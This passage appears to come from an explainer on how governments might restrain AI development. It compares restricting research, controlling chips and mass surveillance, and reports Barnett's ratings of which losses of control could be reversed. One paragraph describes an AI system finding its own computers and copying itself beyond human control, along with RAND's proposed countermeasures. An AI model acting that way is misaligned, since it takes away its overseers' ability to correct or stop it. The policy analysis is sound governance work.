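Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian control could create the attackers it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and one such attacker could be enough. Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies so that governments could identify the dangerous ones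 before anyone builds them. Such a map would be hard to draw for AI, since developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do.

Watching people instead of restricting their computers might still require monitoring the computers. A camera could recognize someone assembling a bomb, but a person starting a training run may only type for a few minutes and leave the room. To detect the run, the camera would have to read the screen, or the computer would have to report what it was doing.

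Watching only AI researchers would be far less intrusive than locking down every device. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* suggests work toward reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that could check a company's work without revealing its secrets. An accurate lie detector would let officials ask a few thousand experts about hidden projects without searching anyone's files, but the government could also use it to question people about their politics.

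### Comparing the routes

| Route | Main cost | Intrusion | What would limit its durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict research | Lost science and free speech | Interviews and monitoring of thousands of researchers | A large breakthrough, or AI that does research |
| Stop making AI chips | Lost uses of AI, and costlier ordinary chips if factories close | Inspection of factories and large sites | Better methods that run on existing computers |
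| Let compute grow, slow software | A faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapses | Close supervision of data centers and AI companies | A broken treaty, or efficient methods that anyone can read |
| Freeze compute, improve software slowly | Models that are harder to oversee | Strict secrecy inside AI companies | Leaks of efficient methods |
| Stay ahead | The dangers of the leader's own AI | Supervision of leading companies, with little effect on households | Attacks that defenders cannot stop in time |
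| Watch everyone | The loss of privacy, and the danger of permanent tyranny | Constant recording of the whole population | Public resistance, or failure to recognize training |

Governments could use several of these measures together. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose combines research restrictions with chip controls, because either would eventually fail without the other.

### Which failures governments could reverse

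Some of these routes remain available longer than others. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and gains from running models longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
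| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better training across scattered computers; failure of research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments. Nearly everything in the top row is information that people can copy, such as a method or a set of weights. A government can replace a weak inspection system or negotiate again with a country that refused inspectors, but a control on research or new models has to be in place before the discovery it is meant to prevent.

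An AI system that could find its own computers and copy itself would be the hardest case. Barnett cites a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. Even these measures might not be enough, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

Barnett's paper recommends that governments find and track chips, keep chipmaking machines in few countries, improve chip monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. It does not ask governments to stop AI development now. These steps would cost much less than a ban and would leave home computers alone, but they would not stop algorithmic progress. Barnett also expects no clear warning before governments lose the option to stop AI development, because nobody knows how many missing chips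 would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.
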